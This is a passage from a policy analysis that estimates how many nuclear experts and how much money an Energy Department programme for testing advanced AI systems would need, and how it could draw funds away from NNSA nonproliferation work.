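The number of people needed would depend on how the department organised the tests. If the bill covered 60 advanced systems a year (counting major updates, and twice as many as in the earlier example), testing would occupy 50 people full time, or ten if automated tests narrowed the systems down first. The programme could reduce the burden further by using nuclear experts only for nuclear questions and hiring other people to study deception, cyberattacks and other risks.

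Funding is the easier part. At $500,000 each, 50 experts would cost $25 million a year, about 5 per cent of the $467.8 million ceiling that, according to Wilkinson, Senate appropriators recommended for Genesis-related work in FY2027. Congress is willing to limit AI spending, as both chambers rejected the administration's $1.2 billion request for AI and quantum computing, but a testing programme would need only a small part of what remains.

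The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't authorise any money, though. The secretary could suggest extra funding in the 360-day plan, long after testing was due to begin. Until then the department would have to use existing budgets, and Nuclear Threat Science, which already leads NNSA's work on AI threats, would be an obvious source. Because that subprogramme is in the nonproliferation account, a law meant to improve AI safety could take money directly from nonproliferation.

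A separate budget line outside that account would prevent this and would also let Congress see how much AI testing costs. To protect the experts' time, Congress would also have to pay for replacements, let evaluators return to nuclear emergencies when necessary, and require NNSA to report the hours evaluators spend on AI. Even with generous funding, nonproliferation would lose some expert time until the replacements were trained.
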